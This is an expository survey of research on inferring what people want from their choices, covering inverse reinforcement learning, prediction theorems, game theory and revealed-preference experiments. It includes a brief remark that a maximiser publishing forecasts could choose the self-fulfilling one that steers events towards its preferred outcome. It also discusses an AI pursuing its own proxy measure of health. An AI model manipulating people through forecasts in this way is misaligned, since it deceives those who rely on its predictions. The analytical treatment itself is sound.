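*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. Most people would say she underestimated the work. A program that allows only for random errors can't distinguish this explanation from the opposite one, in which she overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later. A program that assumes she cares too much about the short term might infer that she enjoys writing through the night.

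Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead of assuming one. Because of the impossibility theorem, they needed some assumptions. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and added one of two others:

- The observer knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.
- The person is close to optimal.

The first is reasonable in competitive games. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* mentions a player serving, who gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing. If the observer knows this, it can try to infer her beliefs instead.

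The tests used simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares had rewards or penalties. Some of these people planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations, or misjudged the risk of slipping. Shah and colleagues scored each method by the share of the maximum possible reward that a perfect planner would collect by following the inferred reward function. Averaged over 12 kinds of simulated people, the score was 67 per cent if the program assumed perfect planning and 80 per cent if it assumed Boltzmann choice. It was 90 per cent if the program learned the planner from tasks with known rewards, and 86 per cent if it started from a perfect planner and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

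Learning lowered the score because the neural network only approximated the planner it replaced. With people who planned perfectly, inference using an exact planner scored 98 per cent, while the method that learned from known rewards scored 87 per cent.

Shah and colleagues also tested how well each method predicted moves on new grids, with the rewards in the same places but the walls moved. These are the results for people who planned perfectly:

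| Method | Reward recovered | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, perfect planning assumed | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Neural network, learned from a perfect starting point | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Neural network, learned from scratch | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Exact planner | 98.1% | 25.7% |

The network that learned from scratch predicted moves best for all 12 kinds of people, but its reward functions were almost useless for identifying what they wanted. The exact planner recovered the most reward but predicted moves worst. Several moves are often equally good on such grids, which lowers every prediction score and may explain part of this gap. Even so, a program can predict behaviour in new surroundings without identifying the goals behind it.

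All the people in this study were simulated, and each kept to one planner throughout. Shah and colleagues concede that real people probably have different biases in different tasks.

### When mistakes carry information

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that an irrational person can reveal more about what she wants than a rational one, if the observer knows how she is irrational. Suppose the woman is perfectly rational and refuses 20 dollars every week. The observer learns only that she dislikes signing by more than 20 dollars' worth. Now suppose she follows Boltzmann choice with β at 0.1 per dollar and refuses 88 per cent of the time. Her odds of refusing are about 7.4 to 1, or exp(2), so refusing must be worth 20 dollars more to her than signing and taking the money, which means she dislikes signing by 40 dollars' worth. The observer must know β to make this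 estimate, because if β were 0.2, the same refusal rate would put her dislike at 30 dollars.

Chan and colleagues prove that, in some simple choices, a Boltzmann chooser's policy reveals exactly which of many reward functions she has, while a rational person's policy reveals nothing about hers.

They also simulated a driver merging into traffic, with four equally likely reward functions that weighted speed differently. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars in every case. Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged. Chan and colleagues scored the observer by the average −log probability it gave to the true reward function, so lower is better. An observer who learned nothing from watching would score log 4, or 1.386. The score was 1.383 for the driver who planned seven steps ahead, so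 watching her was almost useless. For the driver who planned three steps ahead it was 0.690, about the same as narrowing four possibilities down to two.

In a further test on 20 small random environments, seven of eight kinds of irrationality, including over-optimism and short-sightedness, led to better inference than rational behaviour did for at least one strength of the bias. The exception was a bias modelled on prospect theory. Many of the biases made inference worse at other strengths.

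The observer's conclusions suffered much more from a wrong model of the person than from her irrationality. When it assumed Boltzmann choice for someone with a systematic bias, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored her behaviour and kept its original guess. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward because she can't see a larger one further off, and the observer will conclude that she likes the small one nearly as much. The observer often did much better if it knew the kind of bias, even without knowing its strength. Chan and colleagues used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's reward function well enough to check the observer's conclusions.

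### How wrong the model can be

Skalse and Abate (2022) work out when an observer can still infer what a person wants despite being wrong about how she makes decisions. If the observer assumes perfect rationality, any departure from it can make the inference wrong. If he instead assumes Boltzmann choice, he can still identify the best policy for someone who doesn't choose that way, as long as she takes the best action more often than any other. Careless people usually meet this condition, but the woman who gives in to her pride every week does not, because the mistake is her most frequent action.

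They found that the observer must also have the right discount factor and the right model of the person's surroundings, but they expected small errors in these to do little harm. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that this isn't guaranteed. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order. Any error in the discount factor, however small, can put the inferred reward function at a distance of about 0.5 or more from the true one.

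A loan shows how this can happen. Someone borrows 1,000 dollars today and repays 1,250 tomorrow. With a discount factor of 0.8, the repayment counts as 1,000 and the loan is worth nothing to her. With a factor of 0.79, the repayment counts as 987.50, so the loan is worth 12.50. An observer who wrongly assumes 0.8 will think she must have some other reason for borrowing. The mistake grows in proportion to the loan, so even a tiny error in the discount factor can matter if the sums that nearly cancel are large enough.

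The theorem covers every possible reward function, including ones with enormous gains and losses that almost cancel. Most people's wants are probably less extreme. Skalse and Abate accept that ruling out some reward functions could avoid the problem, but the observer would then have to be sure it hadn't ruled out the true one.

They also prove that a tiny error in the observed policy can lead to a large error in the reward function. A woman who signs 50.1 per cent of the time behaves almost exactly like one who signs 49.9 per cent of the time, but under Boltzmann choice they rank the two options in opposite orders. Confusing them does little harm if both are nearly indifferent, but it could do a lot if they care a great deal and choose very carelessly.

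A rational person can also mislead an observer when she is forced to choose between options she can't compare, such as a career in law and one in an orchestra. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that her choices will look as if they contain random errors.

### More data or different data

More observations of the same kind often don't help. A habit of throwing away campaign letters can produce the same refusals as a dislike of signing, and a million more refusals at the same rate would fit both explanations equally well. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a general version of this for programs that learn people's values from their choices between pairs of options. Such a program can't use the choices alone to separate what people would value on reflection from how much attention they pay and what they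 choose by default.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) quantifies the resulting risk. If two possible worlds would produce the same records but require different actions, the probabilities that a procedure relying only on the records will be right in each world add up to at most 1. The procedure will therefore be wrong at least half the time in at least one of them.

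Experiments can reveal more about a person's biases than observation alone. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proves that, for one class of biases, a biased person and an unbiased person in slightly different surroundings can act identically for ever. It also proves that an observer can detect confirmation bias, which depends on what the person already believes, by giving the person a series of trials with no reward. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem because the theorem allows every possible planner, while the experiment distinguishes between only a few kinds that the researcher already thinks plausible.

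People reveal less about their preferences while they are still learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people whose average regret falls towards zero as they gain experience. Without further assumptions, an observer can learn only which action such a person prefers in each situation, not how she ranks the others, and so can't predict what she would choose if her favourite option disappeared. If she follows Boltzmann choice, the observer can also estimate the rest of her reward function, with an error that depends on how often she visits each state.

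When the data allow several reward functions, Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, recommend that an assistant do whatever works best under the least favourable one. Suppose the woman's friend is deciding whether to sign for her. If pride is the problem, signing gains her 20 dollars. If she dislikes signing as much as losing 100 dollars, it leaves her 80 dollars worse off. Leaving the decision to her changes nothing in either case, so a friend following this rule does that. The rule works here because the friend considers only two explanations. If every reward function were possible, any choice could turn out at least half as badly as the worst one, so the friend first needs some assumption about what people are likely to want.

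## Proofs about when behaviour cannot be predicted

An observer who can't work out what a person wants may still learn to predict what she does. Given enough computing power, a predictor can learn any behaviour that follows a rule, even a foolish one. Other theorems describe agents, including some perfectly rational ones, that a predictor can't learn to forecast, usually because their behaviour reacts to the forecast.

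### A predictor that can learn any rule

We can write the woman's weekly decisions as a string of digits, with 1 for signing and 0 for refusing. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a method for predicting any such string. The predictor starts with every hypothesis that a computer program could express and gives each a positive weight, larger for shorter programs. Its forecast is the weighted average of the hypotheses' forecasts. After each week it uses Bayes' rule to move weight towards the hypotheses that gave a higher probability to what she did.

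Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a short proof that mixing forecasts in this way works. Let μᵢ(*x*) be the probability that hypothesis *i* gives to the whole record *x*, and let *w*(*i*) be its starting weight. The predictor's own probability for the record is

ξ(*x*) = Σ *w*(*i*)μᵢ(*x*)

A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them, so ξ(*x*) ≥ *w*(*i*)μᵢ(*x*). Taking logarithms gives

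−log ξ(*x*) ≤ −log μᵢ(*x*) − log *w*(*i*)

The left side is the predictor's total loss under a standard scoring rule, which adds −log *p* each time something happens that the predictor had given probability *p*. The predictor's total loss therefore exceeds that of hypothesis *i* by at most −log *w*(*i*), however long the record grows.

Suppose the woman signs every seventh week because she thinks seven is lucky, and the predictor gave that rule a starting weight of 1 in 1,024. The rule is always right, so its loss is zero, and the predictor's total loss, using base-2 logarithms, cannot exceed 10. Each week in which the predictor gives her actual choice a probability of one half or less adds at least 1 to that total, so there can be at most ten such weeks, whether or not her rule makes sense.

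The method also works when behaviour involves chance. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains that if a computer could calculate the true probabilities behind someone's behaviour, the predictor's forecasts would converge to them. If the woman decides by tossing a fair coin, the predictor will learn to give each option a probability of one half.

People may have a few regular habits even if much of what they do follows no rule. In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) consider strings in which a rule fixes only some of the digits, such as strings where every second digit copies the one before. Earlier work had shown that the predictor's error on the fixed digits shrinks to zero. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that for some patterns the sum of these errors is still infinite, though the sum of their squares is finite.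 A predictor can therefore learn a habit mixed with irregular behaviour, but it may take longer.

Under these guarantees, the total error on a rule that takes *k* bits to describe is at most about 0.69*k*, plus a constant. If a full description of how a person behaves took a billion bits, the theorem would allow a total error of about 690 million. Someone who makes 1,000 choices a day for 80 years makes only about 29 million choices in total, so the theorem would guarantee nothing about predictions made within her lifetime. In practice, a predictor that had already watched many other people could reuse most of what it had learned.

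The method also needs unlimited computation, because no computer can run Solomonoff's predictor exactly. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. Sterkenburg gives a simple form of his argument. For any computable predictor, we can build a string that it never learns by repeatedly adding a digit to which the predictor, given the digits so far, assigns a probability of one half or less. A computer can produce this string, and a second program could predict every digit by simulating the predictor.

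The guarantees also fail if the person reacts to the ideal predictor's forecasts. No computer can calculate those forecasts, so behaviour that depends on them need not match any hypothesis on the list.

### Rational players who can't predict each other

Suppose Ann and Bob play Matching Pennies every day, with Ann winning if the coins match. If the winner always gets a dollar, it is a Nash equilibrium for each to play heads with probability one half, meaning that neither could do better by changing. Ann can't tell which side Bob will show, but her forecast of a one-half chance of heads is correct.

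Foster and Young, in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), change the prizes. The winner gets an ice cream cone if both coins show heads, a milkshake if both show tails, and a coke or a bag of chips if they differ. Neither player knows how much the other likes these things. In the formal version, each player's payoffs include small random amounts, drawn from a continuous range once before play starts, and each player sees only their own payoffs.

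Both players always choose the action with the highest expected payoff, given their forecasts. They may forecast by any method based on the moves so far. Foster and Young count a player as learning to predict if the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the opponent's actual probabilities shrinks to zero, which allows occasional bad forecasts.

The argument is simplest when the players care only about today's prize.

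1. Suppose both players forecast well, and Ann's forecast makes heads the better choice for her. She will certainly play heads.
2. Bob forecasts this, so he will certainly play tails.
3. Ann forecasts that, so tails would have been the better choice for her, which contradicts the first step. Starting with tails, or with Bob, leads to the same contradiction.
4. So if both forecast well, at least one of them must be choosing at random.
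5. A perfectly rational player chooses at random only if both options have exactly the same expected payoff.
6. The probability of an exact tie is zero.

To see why ties are so unlikely, suppose that winning with heads is worth 1 to Bob and winning with tails is worth 1.01. If he thinks Ann will play heads with probability *p*, heads is worth 1 − *p* to him and tails is worth 1.01*p*. These are equal only when *p* is 1/2.01, about 0.4975. He will certainly play heads if his forecast is 0.49 and tails if it is 0.50. By any given day, only finitely many sequences of moves could have occurred, so Bob could have reached only finitely many forecasts. Because his tastes come from a continuous range, the chance that they produce an exact tie at one of those forecasts is zero.

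So every day at least one player forecasts badly. The proof is harder for players who also care about later prizes, because they might reward and punish each other in predictable ways. Foster and Young show that if both forecast well, neither can expect to win much, since one player's gain is nearly the other's loss. Both must then choose at random for many days in a row, which again requires an exact tie. They conclude that if the uncertainty about payoffs is small enough, for almost all payoffs it is certain that someone never learns to predict. The theorem covers two-player games of pure conflict in which, as in Matching Pennies, every equilibrium requires each player to randomise over all their options.

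The result depends on feedback. Ann has to act on her forecast, Bob sees what she does, and he may then change the behaviour she was forecasting.

Irrationality does not cause this failure of prediction, and some kinds of irrationality would make prediction easier. If Bob always played the same side again after it won, Ann would soon notice. A little carelessness might also help. Under Boltzmann choice, Bob's probability of playing heads would change gradually with his forecast instead of jumping at 0.4975. A pair of accurate forecasts would then exist, though the players might not find it.

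Foster and Young also point out that only the players face this difficulty, while an onlooker may see stable averages. For example, if each player expects the other to keep to their past frequencies, the long-run share of heads approaches its equilibrium value. An onlooker could do even better if both players' tastes and forecasting methods were computable, because their moves would then form a computable string, which Solomonoff's predictor could learn. A maximiser may therefore find it easier to predict two strangers playing each other than to predict its own opponent.

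### Learning and optimising

Foster and Young's players don't know each other's tastes. In *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, Nachbar (1996) found a related conflict in games where both players know all the payoffs. A few years earlier, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had shown that Bayesian players learn to predict each other if their starting beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that each gives positive probability to what the other will actually do. Nachbar asked whether players would meet this condition just by being open-minded.

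Suppose Ann and Bob each give some probability to every fixed rule that depends only on the last three rounds. Each could learn to predict any opponent who followed such a rule. But Ann's best plan is to watch Bob until she has identified his rule and then exploit it, which requires her to remember more than three rounds. Bob's best plan is similar, so both use strategies that the other had ruled out. Considering rules that depend on the last ten or thousand rounds doesn't help, because the best plan then requires an even longer memory.

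The general proof starts with Matching Pennies, where for any fixed strategy Ann might use, Bob has one that beats it in every round. If Ann could learn to predict Bob's strategy, she would do better by changing her own. So if her strategy is the best one given her beliefs, she cannot learn to predict his. But Bob's strategy doesn't have to be more complicated than Ann's, since he can work out which side of the coin her strategy will show and show the other. If she thinks it reasonable to consider strategies like her own, she has no good reason to rule his out. Nachbar (1997), the published version of the paper, concludes that in many repeated games each player will choose a strategy that the opponent was certain would not occur.

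Nachbar claims only that open-mindedness can't guarantee that players will predict each other; they may still succeed. Norman (2022) replies in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* that players only need to be able to learn optimal play, not every possible strategy. He shows that this is possible in an important class of games, including coordination games, in which players do well by making matching choices.

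*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) goes further and constructs a large set of strategies whose users learn to predict each other. The strategies are programs that can consult a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. The oracle can answer at random where a definite answer would make itself false. The set contains every computable strategy and also the best responses to reasonable beliefs about the set, so the players' beliefs contain a grain of truth.

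In Matching Pennies, Wyeth and colleagues' players eventually play heads about half the time if they care almost entirely about the current round. Foster and Young's argument doesn't apply to these players, because their payoffs can't be arbitrary real numbers and the oracle can make two options exactly equal in value. An ordinary computer couldn't give the oracle's exact answers. It could get closer and closer to them, but couldn't determine how close it was. The construction still shows that rationality alone doesn't make players unpredictable to each other. The impossibility theorems also depend on what the players can compute and what they believe at the start.

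### Doing the opposite of the forecast

In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), the philosopher Michael Scriven argued that someone who wants to avoid being predicted can do so even in a world without chance. As Ismael (2019) explains in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, one version of the argument doesn't require anyone to tell the person the prediction. If she has the same information as the predictor, she can repeat its calculation, learn the prediction and do something else.

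David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that the predictor and the person can't both have enough time. To predict the person, the predictor has to simulate her reasoning, which includes her simulation of the predictor. Suppose simulating a calculation takes at least a second longer than doing it. If the predictor finishes after P seconds and she finishes after A seconds, then P ≥ A + 1 and A ≥ P + 1. Adding these gives 0 ≥ 2, so they can't both finish. If she has to act by noon and hasn't finished, a faster predictor can work out what she will do when her time runs out.

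Ismael concentrates on a version in which the predictor has to reveal its forecast, so its speed makes no difference. She describes a box that flashes red if someone enters the forecast "green", and green if someone enters "red". A few lines of code would do the same. Such a box falsifies forecasts more reliably than Dostoevsky's Underground Man, and nobody would credit it with free will, so defying a forecast is no evidence of a special human freedom.

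More knowledge or computing power wouldn't help the predictor announce a correct forecast to the box, because the announcement affects what the box does. But anyone else who sees what the predictor entered can predict the box perfectly. The predictor can too, by entering "green" and privately writing down "red".

Announcing a probability doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Nachbar describes an opponent who always goes left if the forecast gives left a probability of one half or less, and right otherwise. Every forecast is then wrong by at least one half. Putnam's proof uses the same trick. If the opponent instead tossed a coin on hearing a forecast of one half, that forecast would be correct.

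A predictor that acts on a secret forecast may reveal it. If the woman knows the campaign office's costs, she can infer from receiving a letter that the office's program put her chance of signing above 1/15. That information is too vague to be worth defying. A shop that sends someone a catalogue of prams reveals a much more definite forecast, and the recipient might resent it enough to shop elsewhere.

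Ismael identifies another limit, which applies even to secret forecasts. To be certain what will happen tomorrow, a predictor would need to know about everything that could affect tomorrow's events. According to relativity, some of these influences will come from places so far away that no signal from them could have reached the predictor yet. The predictor cannot remove this limit, but it hardly matters for forecasting whether the woman will sign next week.

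### Forecasts that make themselves true

A published forecast can still be right when people react to it. In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani argued that a forecaster who knows how people will react can often allow for the reaction.

Suppose a pollster announces that a share *x* of citizens will vote. The higher the forecast, the more people decide that their own vote isn't needed, so actual turnout is 0.8 − 0.5*x*. If the pollster announces 80 per cent, only 40 per cent vote. An announcement of 40 per cent would bring out 60 per cent. The forecast is correct when

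*x* = 0.8 − 0.5*x*

which gives *x* = 0.8/1.5, or about 0.53. If the pollster announces 53.3 per cent, then 53.3 per cent will vote.

Such a forecast exists whenever turnout changes continuously with the announced figure. If the pollster announces 0 per cent, turnout can't be lower than the forecast, and at 100 per cent it can't be higher. For some figure from 0 to 100 per cent, the two must therefore be equal. The argument fails for the box with two lights because the box's response jumps from one colour to the other.

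A crowd of contrary people may be easier to forecast than any one of them. Suppose 1,000 people each vote only if the announced turnout is below a personal limit, with the limits spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent. If a pollster announces 50 per cent, about half of them will vote, so the forecast is accurate even though it affects what many of them do.

The pollster does need to know how people will react, and may have to learn this from earlier elections. In the first example, the pollster could use each election's turnout as the next forecast, because the error would halve each time. A first forecast of 80 per cent would lead to a turnout of 40 per cent, and the next turnouts would be 60, 50 and 55 per cent. If turnout fell by more than one point for each point added to the forecast, the same method would overshoot further each time until turnout reached a limit. A correct forecast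 would still exist, but the pollster would have to find it another way.

Sometimes any of several forecasts would come true if announced. If a trusted forecaster announces that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure. If the same forecaster announces that the bank is safe, it may survive. Ismael gives a purer case, in which someone asks a machine whether the answer it is about to display is "yes". Both "yes" and "no" would be correct, so the machine's information doesn't determine which to display. A maximiser that publishes forecasts could choose whichever correct forecast leads to the outcome it prefers.

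### Predicting a maximiser in a new situation

A perfect maximiser can be hard to predict even if it never reacts to forecasts. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider an observer who watches an agent in one setting and has to predict what it will do in another. They write about AI systems, but their results apply to any agent that meets three assumptions:

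- The agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, according to its own model of what causes what.
- In the familiar setting, its model is right about the effects of every action.
- The observer sees the situations, the actions and the results, including how much utility each result has for the agent.

In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. Forty per cent of patients have a certain blood pressure. At that level, A works for all patients and B works for half. The hospital then admits patients who take a second drug, which brings everybody's blood pressure to that level. The observer wants to know which treatment the AI will choose for them.

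We can think of the new patients as the old ones with their blood pressure changed to a new level. The 40 per cent who were already at that level add a known 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 to A's overall advantage, meaning its average success rate minus B's. Nobody has seen how the other 60 per cent would respond at that level. The AI might believe that B would cure all of them and A none, or the reverse, or anything in between, so they add between −0.6 and 0.6. The AI's estimate of A's overall advantage could therefore lie anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, and the observer can't tell which treatment the AI will choose.

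Bellot and colleagues prove a general test for when an observer can rule out an action. Let *z* be the condition that the change imposes, such as the new blood pressure, and let *Y* be utility, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the agent has no further information about the case, the observer can be sure that it won't choose action *b* exactly when some other action *a* satisfies

E*ₐ*[*Y* | *z*]P*ₐ*(*z*) − E*ᵦ*[*Y* | *z*]P*ᵦ*(*z*) − (1 − P*ᵦ*(*z*)) > 0

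where the subscript β stands for action *b*. The first two terms give the known advantage of *a*, and the last is the share of cases in which nobody has seen the condition. If 90 per cent of the original patients had been at the new blood pressure level, with the same success rates, the left side would be 0.9 − 0.45 − 0.1, or 0.35. The observer could then be sure that the AI would choose A.

Relaxing the assumptions makes prediction harder. For the medical example, Bellot and colleagues calculate the lowest value that each treatment's advantage could have in the AI's model:

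| What the observer can assume | Lowest advantage of A | Lowest advantage of B |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's model is exactly right in the familiar setting | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| Its probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 in total | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| It pursues its own measure of health, which agrees at least 90 per cent of the time when the official measure shows health | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Something about blood pressure will change, but nobody knows what | −1.00 | −1.00 |

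The observer could rule out a treatment only if the other treatment's lowest advantage were above zero. In the last row, past behaviour doesn't help at all. Imperfect rationality has a milder effect. If the agent notices a difference between two actions only when it exceeds some margin, the observer can rule out the worse action only if the better one leads by more than that margin. A nearly rational agent is therefore nearly as predictable as a perfect maximiser.

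Prediction becomes easier if the observer watches the agent in several settings, collects data about the new patients, or learns which factors affect both blood pressure and recovery. More records of the same kind from the old setting wouldn't help, because the calculation already assumes that the observer knows everything those records could show.

The test is also stricter than a forecaster needs, because it depends on what the observer can rule out for certain. A forecaster who thought every value between −0.4 and 0.8 equally likely would put the probability that the AI chooses A at two thirds. The forecaster can't tell from the old records whether the values are equally likely, but could watch which treatment the AI gives the first few patients who take the second drug.

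## Laboratory tests of whether choices are consistent

A theorem about predicting maximisers applies to a person only if her choices are at least roughly consistent. Economists test this by giving people a series of budgets, recording what they buy with each, and checking whether the purchases satisfy the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP). Because the experimenters set the prices and incomes, they know what each participant could have afforded.

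In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv and colleagues tested 1,182 adults from a Dutch survey panel. In each of 25 rounds, a participant saw a line on a graph and chose a position on it, which set how many points went into a blue account and how many into a red one. One line might allow 100 blue points, 50 red points or any mixture in between, so that each red point meant giving up two blue ones. At the end, the computer picked one round and one of the two accounts at random, and paid a euro for every four points in that account. A cautious person could put equal amounts in both accounts, and a gambler could put everything in the one that offered more points. Both strategies can satisfy GARP, which requires only that a participant's choices don't contradict one another.

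### What a random chooser would score

Passing the test means little if almost anybody would pass. In 1987 the economist Stephen Bronars proposed comparing real people with simulated ones who pick a random point on every budget line. The test's power is the share of these random choosers who violate GARP.

The shopper has 10 to spend on Monday, when rice costs 1 and beans cost 2, and 10 on Tuesday, when the prices are reversed. She violates GARP only if she could have afforded each day's bundle on the other day. Monday's bundle is affordable on Tuesday if it contains no more than 10/3 bags of rice. If she chooses at random, with any amount from 0 to 10 bags equally likely, the probability of this is 1/3. By the same reasoning, the probability that Tuesday's bundle is affordable on Monday is also 1/3. The probability of a violation is therefore 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9, and eight out of nine random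 shoppers would pass. If only her income had changed and the prices had stayed the same, nobody could have failed.

Adding budgets raises the test's power quickly, because each pair of budgets is another chance for a contradiction. With 25 budgets, there are 300 pairs. Choi and colleagues simulated 25,000 random choosers on budgets like theirs, and all of them violated GARP. Earlier experiments were often less demanding. *Giving According to GARP* (Andreoni and Miller, 2002) lists one with seven budgets and a power of only 0.49. In another, with 20 budgets and a power of 0.99, between 30 and 50 per cent of participants violated GARP.

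### How consistent people are

Of the 1,182 Dutch participants, 269 (23 per cent) had no violations. The average efficiency index for all participants was 0.881, compared with 0.659 for the random choosers, so participants were about two thirds of the way from random choice to perfect consistency. More than half of the participants, but only about 5 per cent of the random choosers, scored above 0.925. Most people's violations came from a few of their 25 choices, and on average about 22 choices were consistent with one another.

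The average was similar, at 0.870, in the portfolio experiment that Aguiar and Kashaev used, which David Ahn and colleagues published in 2014. Only 20 of its 154 participants satisfied GARP, but each participant made 50 choices and so had more chances to violate it than someone who makes 25. The share of participants who satisfy GARP is therefore a poor way to compare experiments with different numbers of choices.

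Choi and colleagues suggest that someone might violate GARP because she clicks on the wrong point, miscalculates, or uses a rule of thumb to avoid the trouble of working out the best choice. Her preferences might also shift with something the experimenter doesn't observe, such as her expectations. A researcher can't distinguish between these causes using the index alone.

The average consistency index was 0.920 for people under 35 and 0.843 for those aged 65 or over, and it was slightly higher for people with more education. Households had 15 to 19 per cent more wealth on average when the person managing their finances scored one standard deviation higher on the index, even after Choi and colleagues allowed for income, education, occupation and family. They take this as evidence that the experiment measures a general ability to make decisions. The correlation can't establish that, though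 it remained after several attempts to explain it by past income or attitudes to risk.

A high score doesn't guarantee sensible choices. A participant who put everything in the blue account every time would score a perfect 1, even though she would often buy the more expensive points when the cheaper ones were just as likely to pay out. To catch this, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each person's choices with the colours swapped, since the colours shouldn't matter to someone who cares only about money. The average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

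### Consistent giving

Someone who gives money away may look irrational to an observer who expects people to keep it. Andreoni and Miller tested whether such giving is consistent by treating a stranger's money as a good that people can buy. They asked 176 economics students to divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous student. In one decision, each of 60 tokens was worth 1 point if kept and 2 if passed on, and each point was worth 10 cents. The price of giving the other student a point ranged from a quarter of a point to four points. Most students made eight decisions, and the last group of 34 made eleven.

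Eighteen of the 176 subjects violated GARP. If all of them had chosen at random, about 143 would have violated it, since random choosers fail 78 per cent of the time with eight budgets and 95 per cent of the time with eleven. For 14 of the 18, the violations were so slight that the efficiency index was still 1. Only three scored below 0.95, a conventional threshold for near-consistency.

Forty students kept everything. They couldn't fail the test, because always keeping everything maximises one's own payoff, so including them raises the overall pass rate. All 18 students who failed must have been among the other 136, but 87 per cent of those 136 still passed.

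Many of the unselfish students followed a simple pattern. If *s* is the student's own payoff and *o* is the other student's, three short utility functions exactly fit 43 per cent of the students:

| Students | Utility function | Choice with 60 tokens worth 1 kept, 2 passed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | *s* | Keeps all 60 |
| 25 | the smaller of *s* and *o* | Passes 20, so both get 40 points |
| 11 | *s* + *o* | Passes all 60, so the other gets 120 points |

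A forecaster who knew which function a student had could predict her choice in this decision exactly, whether she was generous or selfish.

Some students gave up money to make someone else poorer. In the last group, Andreoni and Miller fixed how many tokens each person would get and let the student decide what a token was worth, from 0 to 10 cents. Eight of the 34 chose less than 10 cents at least once, usually when the other student had more tokens, which reduced both students' earnings. No increasing utility function is consistent with this. Even so, the choices of half of the eight fitted a smooth dislike of inequality.

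Andreoni and Miller then used their students' utility functions to predict the results of other experiments. In one, strangers could cooperate or cheat each other. The functions predicted that people would cooperate between 6 and 22 per cent of the time, and the actual rate was 20 per cent. When each point given up was worth one point to the recipient, these students gave away about 23 per cent of the money, but people gave 9 and 15 per cent in two other studies where even the experimenters couldn't tell who had given what. Andreoni and Miller left those studies out of their comparison because the setting was too different. A utility function over payoffs alone can't explain why secrecy should matter, and a person's choices can be perfectly consistent in each setting while her generosity changes between them.

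### Random shoppers and orderly markets

In *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962), the economist Gary Becker argued that a market can obey the law of demand, with buyers taking less of a good when its price rises, even if no buyer is rational. Peck (2006) gives a short derivation. Suppose each shopper spends a random share α of her income *I* on rice, at a price of *p* per bag, and the rest on beans. She buys α*I*/*p* bags. If the average share is *m*, the average purchase is

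*mI*/*p*

which falls as the price rises, however the shares vary around their average.

Suppose 10,000 shoppers each have 10 to spend and put a random share of it towards rice, with every share equally likely. They will buy about 50,000 bags in total if a bag costs 1, and about 25,000 if it costs 2. If they choose independently, the total at the lower price will usually be within 600 bags of 50,000, an error of about 1 per cent. The best forecast for a single shopper at that price is 5 bags, which will be wrong by 2.5 bags on average, and watching her for another year wouldn't improve the forecast.

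These shoppers also look rational on average. At Monday's prices, the average purchase is 5 bags of rice and 2.5 of beans, and at Tuesday's it is the reverse. Each bundle would have cost 12.5 on the other day, so the averages satisfy GARP. They match the purchases of a shopper who maximises the quantity of rice times the quantity of beans, although nobody in the market is doing that. An economist could use this utility function to predict how a price rise will affect sales, but not what the next customer will buy.

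The crowd is predictable only because the shoppers' whims cancel out. If they all heard a rumour that the rice was mouldy, they would depart from the forecast in the same direction, and adding more shoppers wouldn't make it more accurate.

The economist Israel Kirzner objected that Becker hadn't removed rationality from the market. *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction* (Langlois, 2009) explains that Becker assumed consumers take prices as given. According to an Econlib article, Kirzner's point was that a market can't reach equilibrium unless at least some people act purposefully. The article adds that Becker's argument covers only changes that directly affect which options people have. A rise in the price of rice makes some bundles unaffordable, but the larger bonus in the Pakistani experiment took no options away from the men. If they had ticked the box at random, they would have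 refused equally often whatever the bonus. Fewer of them refused the larger one, so the budget alone can't explain their behaviour.

### Do people keep their scores?

An economist can call one person more rational than another only if people's scores stay much the same when they retake the test. In *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022) found that scores are often less stable than this. In one study, 148 people divided imaginary sums between themselves and their best friend, making 40 choices in each of three formats, then repeated the test. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people, and by common standards it is good above 0.75 and poor below 0.5. For the efficiency index, it was between 0.43 and 0.52, depending on the format. Scores from one format also predicted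 scores from another poorly.

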